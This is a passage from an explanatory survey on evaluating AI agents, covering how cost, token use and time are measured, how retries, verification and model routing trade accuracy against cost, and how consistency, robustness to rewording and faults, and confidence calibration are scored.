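### When dollars, tokens and seconds disagree

Suppose agent A uses 100,000 tokens per task at an average price of $10 per million, and agent B uses 300,000 at $2 per million. B uses three times as many tokens but costs $0.60 per task, while A costs $1.00. If A's provider then cuts its prices by 80%, A costs $0.20 per task and becomes the cheaper agent, though neither agent has changed.

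Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists o3 at $8 per million output tokens in September 2026, and GPT-5.5 at $30. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and tokens for three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars for only one.

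Token counts are more stable and can reflect a lasting trait of a model. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models in one scaffold on 500 software bugs, four times each. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per bug than GPT-5. The models ranked in roughly the same order by token use on the 230 bugs that all of them fixed and on the 100 that none did, so success on harder problems does not explain the gap.

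Token counts are hard to compare because models divide text into tokens differently, a large model does more computation per token than a small one, and a total that adds cached input to output mixes very cheap tokens with expensive ones. The most useful record lists how many tokens of each type were used and the date of the prices, so that later readers can recalculate the bill.

Elapsed time is harder to compare. Kapoor and colleagues ran many agents in parallel, which can exceed a provider's rate limits, so the measured times can include waiting to retry. They warn that their timings may not represent ordinary use. Hardware also affects the comparison. Anthropic points out that agents install software and run programs as part of the task, so agents with different computing resources and time limits "aren't taking the same test".

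A run may also be slow for reasons that have little to do with the model, such as a ten-minute test suite, which a faster model would not shorten. *MyAG* (Zhang, 2026) timed a web agent's actions separately from its model calls. Scrolling made up 29% of the actions but 11% of the time they took, with each scroll taking about one second and each click 3.7 seconds. In *TraceLab*, tool calls longer than a minute made up 4% of calls but 85% of the time spent on tools.

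### Averages and expensive outliers

The average *TraceLab* session cost $9.70, but the median cost was $0.61. The most expensive 1% of sessions cost at least $178 each and account for at least $1.78 of the average. Few sessions cost close to the average, but a budget based on the median will be too small.

Evaluators therefore report percentiles as well. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines the 95th percentile of time, or p95, by sorting N runs from fastest to slowest and taking the time of the run at position 0.95N, rounded up. If 94 of 100 runs take two minutes and six take an hour, the median is two minutes, the average is about five and a half minutes, and p95 is an hour.

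Predicting which tasks will be expensive is difficult. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between agents' token use and human experts' estimates of how long each bug would take to fix. When the agents inspected the code and estimated their own token use before starting, their estimates were consistently too low, and the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39. For two older Claude models, making the estimate cost more than twice as much as doing the task. Repeated runs on the same bug can also differ widely in cost, so even a perfect forecast for a task would miss some of the variation. A hard spending limit is safer than relying on forecasts, although it stops some slow runs that would have succeeded.

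### What current evaluations report

Artificial Analysis publishes cost, tokens and time per task for its index of coding agents. It averages the attempts at each task, then the tasks in each benchmark, and gives its three benchmarks equal weight. Since November 2026 it has calculated cost from the token counts in the benchmark runs and live measurements of each model's cache hit rate, because the hit rate during one test may be unusual. If an attempt has no data for a measure, it leaves the attempt out of that average instead of counting it as zero. This is sensible, but the average will be too low if long runs are more likely to be missing data.

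Artificial Analysis measures time only while the agent is running, excluding environment start-up and grading. It calculates cost from pay-per-token prices. It says that this figure is not what subscribers pay and that it leaves out infrastructure, engineering and supervision.

Agent Arena is a leaderboard based on what people actually ask agents to do, so it has no fixed set of tasks to average over. Arena, which runs it, analyzed more than 1.7 million sessions and divided them into tasks. For example, if a user spends four turns getting sheet music rearranged for violin and then moves on to something else, those four turns count as one task. Later tasks cost more because the agent rereads what came before, and people stay longer with models they like, so counting every task would make good models look expensive. Arena therefore counts at most the first three tasks of a session.

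This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it leaves out the long sessions that can make up most of a heavy user's bill. Arena shows cost at the 25th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which helps with outliers among the tasks it counts. Users still bring different tasks to different models, so the figures are less controlled than a benchmark's.

In UniACE, Zhu and colleagues record four measures for each run: steps, input tokens, output tokens and elapsed time. The common scaffold makes tool calls one at a time, so step counts are comparable across runs. Different measures can rank two models in opposite orders. On a set of lateral-thinking puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash scored 32.3% and GPT-5-mini 27.3%. Gemini took slightly fewer steps, 17.4 against 19.5, but read 34 times as many input tokens, about 1.54 million per task. In the traces, Gemini went back over earlier reasoning and reworded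 actions it had already tried, sometimes in runaway loops.

Time is the least informative of the four measures. On a database benchmark, GPT-5-mini averaged about 30,000 output tokens and eight minutes per task. On a coding benchmark, it averaged 33,000 tokens and almost three hours, in fewer steps. These averages don't show whether the programs were slow, the provider was busy or a few runs had stalled. UniACE reports no dollar costs, so a buyer must estimate them by applying prices to its token counts, which don't separate out cached input.

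### Tracing spending to useful steps

A bill can be broken down by step, but a step's cost doesn't show whether it was useful. Bai and colleagues followed one Claude Sonnet 4.5 run round by round. The cost of rereading the history rose steadily, and costs spiked when the agent opened files, ran tests or wrote scripts. When they compared repeated runs on the same bug, they found that agents returned to the same files to view and edit them more often in the more expensive runs. On the bugs that every model fixed, about half of the file actions by the higher-cost models were repeats. Some of this repetition is probably waste, but an agent that reopens a file after editing it may be checking its work.

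Liu and Li compare ways to tell the two apart. The least resource-intensive use indirect signs of progress, such as whether the agent reached a subgoal or how often runs continued from that point succeed. These signs show that a step came before success, but not that it helped. Another method, TRACER, links each claim in an agent's answer to the tool calls that support it, which identifies calls that contributed nothing to the answer. But a call that supports a claim may still be unnecessary if the agent would have succeeded without it.

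The most direct test is to remove the step and run the rest of the task again. If U(τ) is the score of run τ, the contribution of step e is

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ without e)

The agent that checked out twice scored 0, but would have scored 1 without the second checkout. Besides using resources, that step therefore contributed 0 − 1 = −1 to the score.

Removing one step at a time can mislead when steps duplicate each other. Suppose an agent looks up the same price on two websites when one would have been enough. Removing either search changes nothing, so both get a contribution of zero, yet removing both makes the task fail. Shapley values, a method from game theory, avoid this by averaging a step's contribution over every order in which the steps could be added. Only the first search added makes a difference, and each search comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a contribution of one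 half.

The calculation quickly becomes impractical. A run of 20 steps has 2²⁰, or just over a million, possible subsets of steps, and each subset would need several replays because models are partly random. The evaluator must also be able to restore the environment exactly for each replay, which is possible with synthetic business records but not with sent emails or live websites.

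## How task performance trades against cost

Developers can often raise an agent's success rate by letting it retry a task, letting it reason longer before it acts, or checking its work more thoroughly before it submits. All of these use more tokens, so a buyer needs to know how much the success rate rises for each extra dollar spent.

### One retry, worked through

Suppose an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks at $1 per attempt, and a free, perfect check detects failures. If the agent retries once after each failure, it makes a second attempt on 40% of tasks and succeeds on 60% of those. Its success rate rises to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 84%, and its average cost per task rises to $1 + 0.40 × $1 = $1.40. A rival that succeeds on 80% of tasks at $2 is now worse on both axes, although it has the higher success rate when each agent gets one attempt. The first agent's average cost per success is $1.67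 with or without the retry.

This assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. The earlier agent succeeds 90% of the time on half its tasks and 30% of the time on the other half. One retry also brings its cost to $1.40, but its success rate rises only from 60% to 75% (99% on the easy half and 51% on the hard half).

The check may also be wrong. If it passes every correct result and 20% of wrong ones, the agent sometimes stops when it should have tried again.

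| | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% | $1.00 |
| One retry, equally hard tasks, perfect check | 84% | $1.40 |
| One retry, unequal tasks, perfect check | 75% | $1.40 |
| One retry, equally hard tasks, faulty check | 79% | $1.32 |
| One retry, unequal tasks, faulty check | 72% | $1.32 |

With either complication, the retrying agent no longer dominates the $2 rival, because it is cheaper but succeeds less often. Twelve extra percentage points for 32 cents may still be a good purchase, depending on what a success is worth. If each check costs 50 cents, the 84% agent costs $2.10 per task and is no longer cheaper than the rival.

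Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the chance that the check accepts a correct result, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The chance that it accepts an attempt is then s = τp + f(1 − p). If the agent may make N attempts and submits one that the check accepts, or nothing if there is none, its success rate on a task is

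S(N) = (τp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted results that are correct, which does not change with more attempts. The second is the chance that the check accepts one of the attempts, which approaches 1 as attempts increase. For the faulty check and equally hard tasks, the first factor is 0.60/0.68, so the success rate can never exceed about 88%. More attempts also let through more wrong results, on 8% of tasks with one attempt, 10.6% with two, and almost 12% with unlimited attempts.

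### Repeated failures and faulty checks in practice

Both complications are large in real data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older model, had an average success rate of 27% on a set of 128 mathematics problems. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one correct answer on 96% of them. Iyengar puts the real figure at 61%, which is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Agents built by different teams also share weaknesses. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software bugs, including 26 that none of the 175 submitted agents fixed.

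Extra checking has the same problem when the checkers share blind spots. With 64 candidate answers per question, taking nine votes from model judges instead of one added 4.8 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but almost nothing on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. On MATH-500, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers, so a majority vote tended to confirm the mistake.

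A check can make an agent worse by rejecting good work. In Iyengar's analysis of a coding agent, a single unchecked attempt fixed 32.5% of bugs. When a model judge had to approve the fix first, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. The best policy was no check when the agent had one attempt, a lenient check when it had two, and a stricter one when it had four or more.

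Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how far repeated attempts can raise accuracy on programming problems. They used short test suites to decide which programs to accept and much longer ones to judge whether those programs were correct. Some weaker models could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they retried, because too many of the programs that passed the short suite were wrong. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for every wrong program that passed. Even if attempts were free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and it could be zero when the harm from a wrong program exceeded the benefit of a correct one.

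Iyengar also found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the short tests, compared with only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. This is compatible with the earlier result because a strong model writes few wrong programs, so they can make up a small share of the programs that pass even if each one is harder to catch. A developer who changes the model therefore has to measure again how often the check passes wrong programs.

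### Simple retries against elaborate agents

The Princeton University group behind *AI Agents That Matter* ran its retry experiments in 2024, when agent papers rarely compared their designs with plain retries. Each HumanEval problem came with a few example tests that the agent could run itself, while separate tests decided the grade. The group built three baselines around the example tests:

- **Retry** calls GPT-4 up to five times, stopping when the example tests pass.
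- **Warming** does the same but gradually raises the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's output is.
- **Escalation** starts with a small, cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves through two others to GPT-4 as the tests fail.

The elaborate agents included LDB, which debugs a program by following its execution; Reflexion, which writes a critique of each failed attempt; and LATS, which searches a tree of alternative solutions. Each cost below is the total for all 164 problems, averaged over five runs.

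| Agent | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, called once | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB with GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion with GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LATS with GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |

LATS cost about 55 times as much as warming and was no more accurate than a single call to GPT-4. LDB was as accurate as warming but cost 2.6 times as much. Escalation cost 86% less than one GPT-4 call but scored 4.6 points lower, partly because some programs from the cheaper models passed the example tests but failed the final ones.

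HumanEval is unusually well suited to retrying because its problems are short and come with a way to check the answer. The group accepted that elaborate methods might help more on harder programming tasks, but simple designs have sometimes done as well there too. Liu and Li cite Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of finding the bug, writing a patch and testing it, and which matched more elaborate agents at lower cost.

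The Princeton group also tried optimizing cost and accuracy together. It used HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and an agent scored a point if it retrieved all the right articles. DSPy, a tool for tuning prompts automatically, improves accuracy by adding worked examples to the prompt, but these examples make every call more expensive. The group instead searched for settings that kept accuracy high while using few tokens on examples, varying the choice and number of examples, the temperature and the formatting instructions.

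With GPT-3.5, the resulting agent scored 50.9% and cost 17 cents per 100 questions, while two standard DSPy methods scored 47.0% and 49.5% and cost about 38 cents. With Llama-3-70B, cost fell by 41%, but accuracy also fell, from about 62% to 60%. The search cost $2.71 for GPT-3.5 and $3.84 for Llama. The savings covered that cost within 1,350 questions, a small number for an agent in regular use.

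### Costs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues extended the comparison to nine benchmarks in 2025. The most expensive model they ran reached the frontier of accuracy and cost on only one. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on a benchmark's frontier. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost less than a hundredth as much per token as Claude Opus 4.1, reached the frontier on seven. A very cheap agent can do so with a low success rate, so this result does not mean that Gemini 2.0 Flash was good at the tasks.

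Longer reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. The group compared lower and higher reasoning settings of the same model in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and in 21 of them the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy. If reasoning had no effect, chance alone would produce such results in about half the combinations, so this is weak evidence that reasoning does harm. The "high" setting for Anthropic's models was also modest, at 4,096 tokens. Verification looked more promising, as agents that took explicit steps to check their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. However, agents may also find it easier to verify their work on easier tasks.

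On the web navigation benchmark Online Mind2Web, an agent combining the SeeAct scaffold with GPT-5 cost $171, while one combining the Browser-Use scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577. According to Princeton University's *HAL* website, the cheaper agent was also slightly more accurate, at 42.3% against 40.0%. These differences can't be attributed to the scaffold alone, because the models differed too. Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, so a buyer has to choose the scaffold and model together.

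A better scaffold can also improve performance while lowering cost. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce published research, the website's best result for the original CORE-Agent scaffold is 51.1% at $412, with Claude Opus 4.1. The newer Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% at $87 with the Claude Code scaffold. Part of that gain comes from the newer model, but the group reports that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

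In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalyzed the leaderboard's logs and found that its frontiers are less exact than they look. In 27 of the 35 steps they examined from one frontier agent to the next more expensive one, across seven benchmarks, the difference in accuracy was too small to rule out chance. On 48 software bugs, for instance, the leading agent cost $170.78 and fixed seven more bugs than a contender that cost $34.16. The sets of bugs they fixed differed enough that the gap could be due to chance. The gap may also be real, so a buyer with many bugs to fix would want to test both agents further.

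Some of the published costs were also wrong. Most matched the recalculated figures, but those for two Anthropic runs were about ten and twelve times too high, probably because the logs had counted cached tokens twice. By the recalculated figures, agents spent more on the bugs they usually failed to fix. Attempts at the hardest bugs, which fewer than 30% of the runs fixed, cost $4.38 on average, compared with $2.59 for bugs of medium difficulty.

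### Mixing agents and the convex hull

Kapoor and colleagues draw a stricter frontier than Pareto dominance alone would give. Their frontier allows for sending each task to one of two agents at random, which puts average success and cost on the straight line between the two. If one agent succeeds on 80% of tasks at $1.00 and another on 74% at $0.20, an even split gives 77% at $0.60. Neither agent alone dominates a third that succeeds on 75% at $0.60, but the third falls below the frontier because the even split succeeds more often at the same cost.

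The leaderboard therefore uses the upper edge of the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points. An agent below that edge is a poor choice for anyone who can split problems between agents. GPT-4 called once on HumanEval is an example. No single agent in the Princeton tests beat it on both accuracy and cost, but sending 24% of the problems to escalation and the rest to warming would have solved about 91.2% instead of 89.6% for the same $1.93.

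The hull also includes the origin, where success and cost are both zero, because a company can always leave a task undone. This puts an agent that succeeds on 10% of tasks at $0.15 each off the frontier, since giving three quarters of the tasks to the $0.20 agent and skipping the rest achieves 55.5% success for the same money. The first segment of the frontier always runs from the origin to the agent with the lowest cost per success.

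These mixtures only exist as averages over many tasks. Someone with a single important job cannot get 77% of a result, and customers may object to being randomly assigned the weaker agent. Including the origin also assumes that skipping a task is harmless, which is wrong when somebody is waiting for an answer.

### The frontier in 2026

A high price does not reliably indicate high performance. *EEGAgentBench* (2026) tested 19 models as agents on the analysis of EEG data, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. A full evaluation cost between $15 and $2,397 for each model. Claude Opus 4.6, the most expensive, scored 0.463, while GPT-5.6 Sol led with 0.631 at $724 and MiniMax-M3 scored 0.530 at $94. These costs ignore discounts for cached input, so they probably overstate the bills for agents that reread a long history. In a smaller test with 21 web-programming tasks, Ruby on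 Rails (2026) found that GLM 5.3 Flash matched Grok 4.6's score of 83% at one-fifteenth of the cost.

The most expensive option is sometimes the best one. Arena scores models in Agent Arena on "net improvement", which draws on signals such as task completion and tool reliability. On a recent performance-cost frontier, which includes a model dated October 17, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum effort has both the highest score, +20.35%, and the highest cost, $6.17 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol scores +13.72% at $0.75 per task. Whether the extra 6.6 points are worth paying about eight times as much depends on the work.

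Higher effort also improves results more visibly here than in the 2025 tests, at least for some models. GPT-6 Luna rises from −4.80% at low effort to −1.04% at medium and +2.86% at maximum, while its cost rises from one cent to eight. But in August, Arena (2026) reported Claude Opus 5 at +12.19% for $1.78 at high effort and +11.95% for $3.31 at maximum. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, which plots models at several reasoning levels, performance typically plateaus as thinking time grows. The 2025 finding therefore holds in a weaker form. More effort often helps up to a point, and that point differs between models.

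Arena's frontier uses ordinary dominance rather than a hull, so it compares each model with other single models and not with mixtures of them. GPT-6 Astra is on the frontier with a score of +15.15% at $4.12. If the published costs were averages, a mixture of GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 would score about +17.8% for the same money. However, Arena publishes median costs, which do not combine this way, so the comparison is only suggestive.

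Price per token can make an agent look more or less expensive than it is per task. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's did in September. But in Artificial Analysis's (2026) index of coding agents, Astra tied Claude Fable 5.1 at about 60% of the cost per task, because it used the fewest tokens of any agent.

*What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?* (Simhadri, 2026) directly tested the methods that use more tokens to raise accuracy, with one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The baseline was ReAct, a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. ReAct scored 38.3% on HotPotQA and 75.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that need few tools. The table gives each method's gain over ReAct and its token use as a multiple of ReAct's.

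| Method | HotPotQA gain | Tokens | GSM8K gain | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review one finished run and revise the answer | +0.9 points | 1.4× | +10.2 points | 1.3× |
| Majority vote over three runs | +6.1 | 3.0× | +3.5 | 3.1× |
| Model combines three runs into one answer | +4.5 | 3.9× | +12.0 | 3.7× |
| Reflexion, up to seven runs | +7.7 | 5.1× | +9.0 | 1.5× |

A single review is well worth running on the mathematics problems but nearly worthless on the research questions. An arithmetic mistake is visible in the trace, but if the agent never found the right article, it has to search again, and each new search adds text for the model to read. The Reflexion figures are too favorable because Simhadri stopped its retries as soon as the answer matched the answer key. A deployed agent has no answer key, so it would sometimes stop at a wrong answer or continue past a right one.

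### Routing between cheap and expensive models

A random mixture chooses a model without regard to the task. A router is meant to do better by predicting which tasks the cheap model can handle. The usual rule picks the model with the higher r − λc, where r is the predicted chance of success, c is the cost, and λ is how much success a dollar is worth. Suppose λ is 0.2 per dollar, the expensive model has an 80% chance of success and costs $1.00, and the cheap model costs $0.10. The expensive model scores 0.60. The router picks the cheap model if its predicted chance is 70%, for a score of 0.68, but not if it is 50%, for a score of 0.48.

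Predicting that chance from the instructions alone is hard, because two similar bug reports can stem from different causes, such as a typing error and a flaw across several files. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the cheap model work for three turns before deciding whether to switch to the expensive one. A small model trained on earlier runs uses this partial trace to estimate whether the cheap model will succeed. If the estimate is high enough, the cheap model continues. Otherwise the expensive model starts again from the original instructions, and the total cost includes the three abandoned turns.

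They compare a router with randomly assigning tasks to a cheap or an expensive model. On their scale, 0 means no better than random assignment, and 1 means matching the expensive model's success rate at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the expensive one, the router scored 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified, about 0.15 higher than a version that saw only the instructions. At some settings, it fixed more bugs than the expensive model alone, because each model could fix some bugs that the other could not.

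Son and colleagues chose to restart, which discards the cheap model's work, because a model that reads another's reasoning tends to inherit its mistakes. *TACIT-Switch* (2026) instead passes the history to the expensive model, which adds the cost of reading it. A router can also choose a model for every step, though *TwinRouterBench* (2026) points out that many earlier benchmarks allowed only one choice per task. Frequent switching gives up cached input, but in tests of tool calling, *Switchcraft* (2026) found that choosing afresh at every turn was worthwhile even with caching. Staying with the current model where possible cost 7.3% more for similar accuracy, and choosing only at the first turn lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

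Routing tasks among models helps little when one cheap model is good enough for almost all of them. *Scrouting* (2026) describes a system in which a small model searches the code for the relevant files and passes its findings to a model that writes the fix. The system solved 159 of 266 programming tasks, about as many as Claude Opus 4.6 alone, at $0.23 per solved task. Its router sent 263 of the 266 to the cheapest model and added no solutions, so the benefit came from the search. In the same tests, Kimi K2.5 alone solved 149 tasks at about $0.19 per solved task, while GPT-5.2 solved 139 at about $1.09. A router choosing between those two would have to identify the tasks that only GPT-5.2 could solve and send it only those.

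## Robustness to repeated runs, rewording and faults

Success rates and costs are averages over many runs, but a customer usually gets only one. That run can differ from the average because language models are partly random, or because something around the agent has changed, such as the wording of a request or the state of a tool. The robustness axis covers both kinds of variation. Consistency is how similar an agent's results, actions and costs are when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness in the narrow sense is how much of its performance the agent keeps when something changes. Deliberate attacks need separate tests because an attacker looks for the change that does the most damage.

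### Pass^k for two agents with 90% success

The usual measure of repeated success is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed. It comes from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. If an agent succeeds on task t with probability pₜ, and attempts are independent, then over T tasks

pass^k = (1/T) Σ pₜᵏ

Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while agent B always solves the same nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth. Both have a success rate of 90%. Their pass^5, the chance of solving a task on all five attempts, is 0.9⁵, or 59%, for A and 90% for B.

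An agent that averages 90% can't have a pass^5 below A's or above B's. The closer its pass^5 is to B's, the more its failures cluster on particular tasks. Over its three rounds of CRM-Agent-Bench, Gemini 3.8 Flash's failures clustered more like B's than A's.

Evaluators estimate pass^k from n recorded attempts at a task, c of them successful, by computing C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. If four of five attempts succeed, pass^3 is 4/10, or 40%. Cubing the observed 80% success rate would give 51%, and this method overestimates pass^3 on average. When k equals n, a single failure lowers a task's score from 1 to 0.

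B's advantage matters less when a person reviews the output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a coding assistant can be useful for this reason, even if it fails unpredictably.

### How the Princeton study measured consistency

The same researchers ran the broadest of these tests, on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench, with one scaffold for each. GAIA has 165 questions, each with one correct answer, that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The researchers removed the 24 τ-bench airline tasks that had errors and used the remaining 26. They planned to run every task five times unchanged, then with five rewordings of the instructions, with altered data formats, and with faults injected into tool calls with probability 0.2.

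Models that allowed it ran at a temperature of zero, which removes deliberate randomness from word choice. Some variation remains because servers group requests differently from moment to moment and small rounding differences can change a word. Reasoning models have no temperature setting, so they ran at their defaults.

To score how often repeated runs agree, the researchers take the observed success rate p̂ₜ on each task and compute outcome consistency:

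C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run has the same result and 0 if the runs split evenly. Agent A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. Agent B scores 1, even on the task it always fails, because the formula measures only agreement between runs.

This formula corrects the one in the first version of the study, which scored every task with mixed results as zero, so four successes in five counted the same as an even split. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's dashboard, explains that the original formula overestimated variance by a factor of K/(K − 1), where K is the number of runs. This made the score negative for any task with mixed results, and the researchers had negative scores rounded up to zero. Four successes in five now score 0.36. *New Paper*, the post that announced the first version, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, which isn't comparable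 with the current figures.

The corrected score still depends on the number of runs. With only five runs, agent A would succeed every time on 59% of tasks and look perfectly consistent on them, so its average score would be about 0.71 instead of 0.64. With three runs, the average would be 0.76.

That matters because the published τ-bench results appear to rest on three runs per task, despite the plan for five. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 79.5%. Three runs of each of the 26 tasks would produce that figure with 62 successes in 78 runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 runs, the total for five per task, rounds to it. The outcome consistency of 0.829 also fits three runs per task, with unanimous results on 21 tasks and mixed results on five. If so, GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks every time, a pass^3 of 69% or 73%, compared with 50% for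 an agent like A with the same accuracy.

### Different actions and different bills

An agent can also reach the same result by different routes, which makes its work harder to audit. Rabanser and colleagues compare the actions in every pair of runs on a task in two ways:

- Distributional consistency ignores order. It compares the share of each type of action, such as searches or file edits, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for two identical mixes and 1 for two with nothing in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence.
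- Sequence consistency uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. The score is 1 minus the average distance, after dividing each distance by the length of the longer sequence.

Suppose one run searches, reads, edits and tests, while another reads, searches, edits and tests. Both runs have the same mix of actions, so distributional consistency is 1. Turning one sequence into the other requires substituting two of the four actions, so sequence consistency is 0.5.

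All 15 agents scored higher on distributional consistency than on sequence consistency. For GPT-5.5 on GAIA, the scores were 0.71 and 0.53. The researchers conclude that agents reliably choose similar types of action but vary in when they take them. But part of the gap comes from the formulas. If one run is search, read, edit, edit and the other is search, read, read, edit, the agent has changed one action and reordered nothing, yet distributional consistency is above 0.9 and sequence consistency is 0.75.

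Resource consistency measures how much spending varies. For each resource, such as cost, time or model calls, the researchers divide the standard deviation across successful runs by the mean. They average these ratios, called coefficients of variation, and convert the average to a score:

C_res = e^(−average coefficient of variation)

If an agent's cost varies by 20% of its mean and its time by 40%, the average is 0.3 and the score is about 0.74. GPT-5.5 scored 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA, which correspond to average variation of about 17% and 49%. A budget for web research would therefore need a much larger margin than one for airline bookings. Spending also became less predictable on harder GAIA questions for most models. Gemini and many Claude models took far more actions on those questions.

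Low scores on these measures aren't always a defect. An agent that can take several routes may cope better when one is blocked, and a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas on every run would be a poor one. For tasks where variety is welcome, the researchers therefore suggest leaving out the measures of actions.

### Rewording, new formats and broken tools

To measure robustness in the narrow sense, Rabanser and colleagues divide accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy and cap the result at 1:

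R = min(Acc_changed / Acc₀, 1)

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% and one whose accuracy falls from 20% to 18% both score 0.90, the ratio of new accuracy to old. Because the ratio uses totals, an agent that fails ten tasks it used to pass but passes ten it used to fail scores 1.

GPT-4o reworded the instructions to imitate how people type, with abbreviations, fragments and small mistakes. For example, it turned a formal question about the population of a capital city into a note ending "latest census pls". In τ-bench, the simulated customer used the new style for the rest of the conversation.

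The format changes left the information the same. In a flight record, they might write the departure as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", rename the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber", and nest the whole record inside another layer of data. The injected faults were mostly timeouts, server errors, rate limits and failed connections, with a few incomplete or empty responses.

Agents handled the faults and new formats much better than the rewording. The 15 agents on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA averaged 0.97 for faults, 0.98 for new formats and 0.82 for rewording. Rewording scores ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. Only GPT-5.2 scored below 0.95 for faults, where it kept 62% of its accuracy.

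The fault test was milder than the injection rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the code around each tool retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about one fault in ten (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore reaches the agent, so it sees a fault in about 2% of all calls. In a run of 20 calls, the agent would see no faults about two thirds of the time. The near-perfect scores show that agents can tolerate an occasional broken call, but they are little evidence of how agents would handle a tool that stays down for an hour.

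The rewording test may be harsher than intended, because a paraphrase can lose information. The researchers removed stray formatting and very short versions, but they don't describe checking that each version kept its meaning. In one of their examples, which used a stronger rewording setting than the main tests, a customer with "3 checked bags" instead says they will "have a few bags with me", three in total. The new request doesn't specify checked bags, so an agent that didn't add them would still have followed the request it received.

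Rewording hurt several models more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has few valid actions, so a slight misreading often leads to the same tool call. An agent searching the open web may take a different path from the first query onward and never recover. The format test on GAIA also changed the wording of the questions, for instance by adding "please" and "thank you", so it overlapped with the rewording test. It had much less effect than the rewording test, which suggests that agents tolerate small changes in wording and struggle with larger ones.

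### Whether an agent knows when it has failed

Inconsistent agents would be easier to use if they could identify which of their runs had failed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. They converted the rating to a probability cᵢ and compared it with the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

To measure calibration, the researchers sort N results into bins of similar confidence, and for each bin b, containing n_b results, compare the average confidence c̄_b with the success rate ȳ_b:

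P_cal = 1 − Σ (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score combines the two qualities by penalizing the squared error of each rating:

P_brier = 1 − (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Two hypothetical agents each succeed on eight tasks out of ten. One always reports 80% confidence, while the other reports 90% when it succeeds and 40% when it fails.

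| | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reports 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Reports 90% or 40% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence ratings are useless for choosing which results to check. With the second agent, a person could catch every failure by reviewing only the low-confidence results.

The Brier score can also improve just because an agent succeeds more often. An agent that always reported its true success rate p as its confidence would score 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 when p is 50% and 0.84 when p is 80%. Some high scores are unimpressive against this baseline. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844 on τ-bench, but it would have scored 0.837 by reporting 79.5% every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83 and would have scored 0.85 by always reporting its own success rate.

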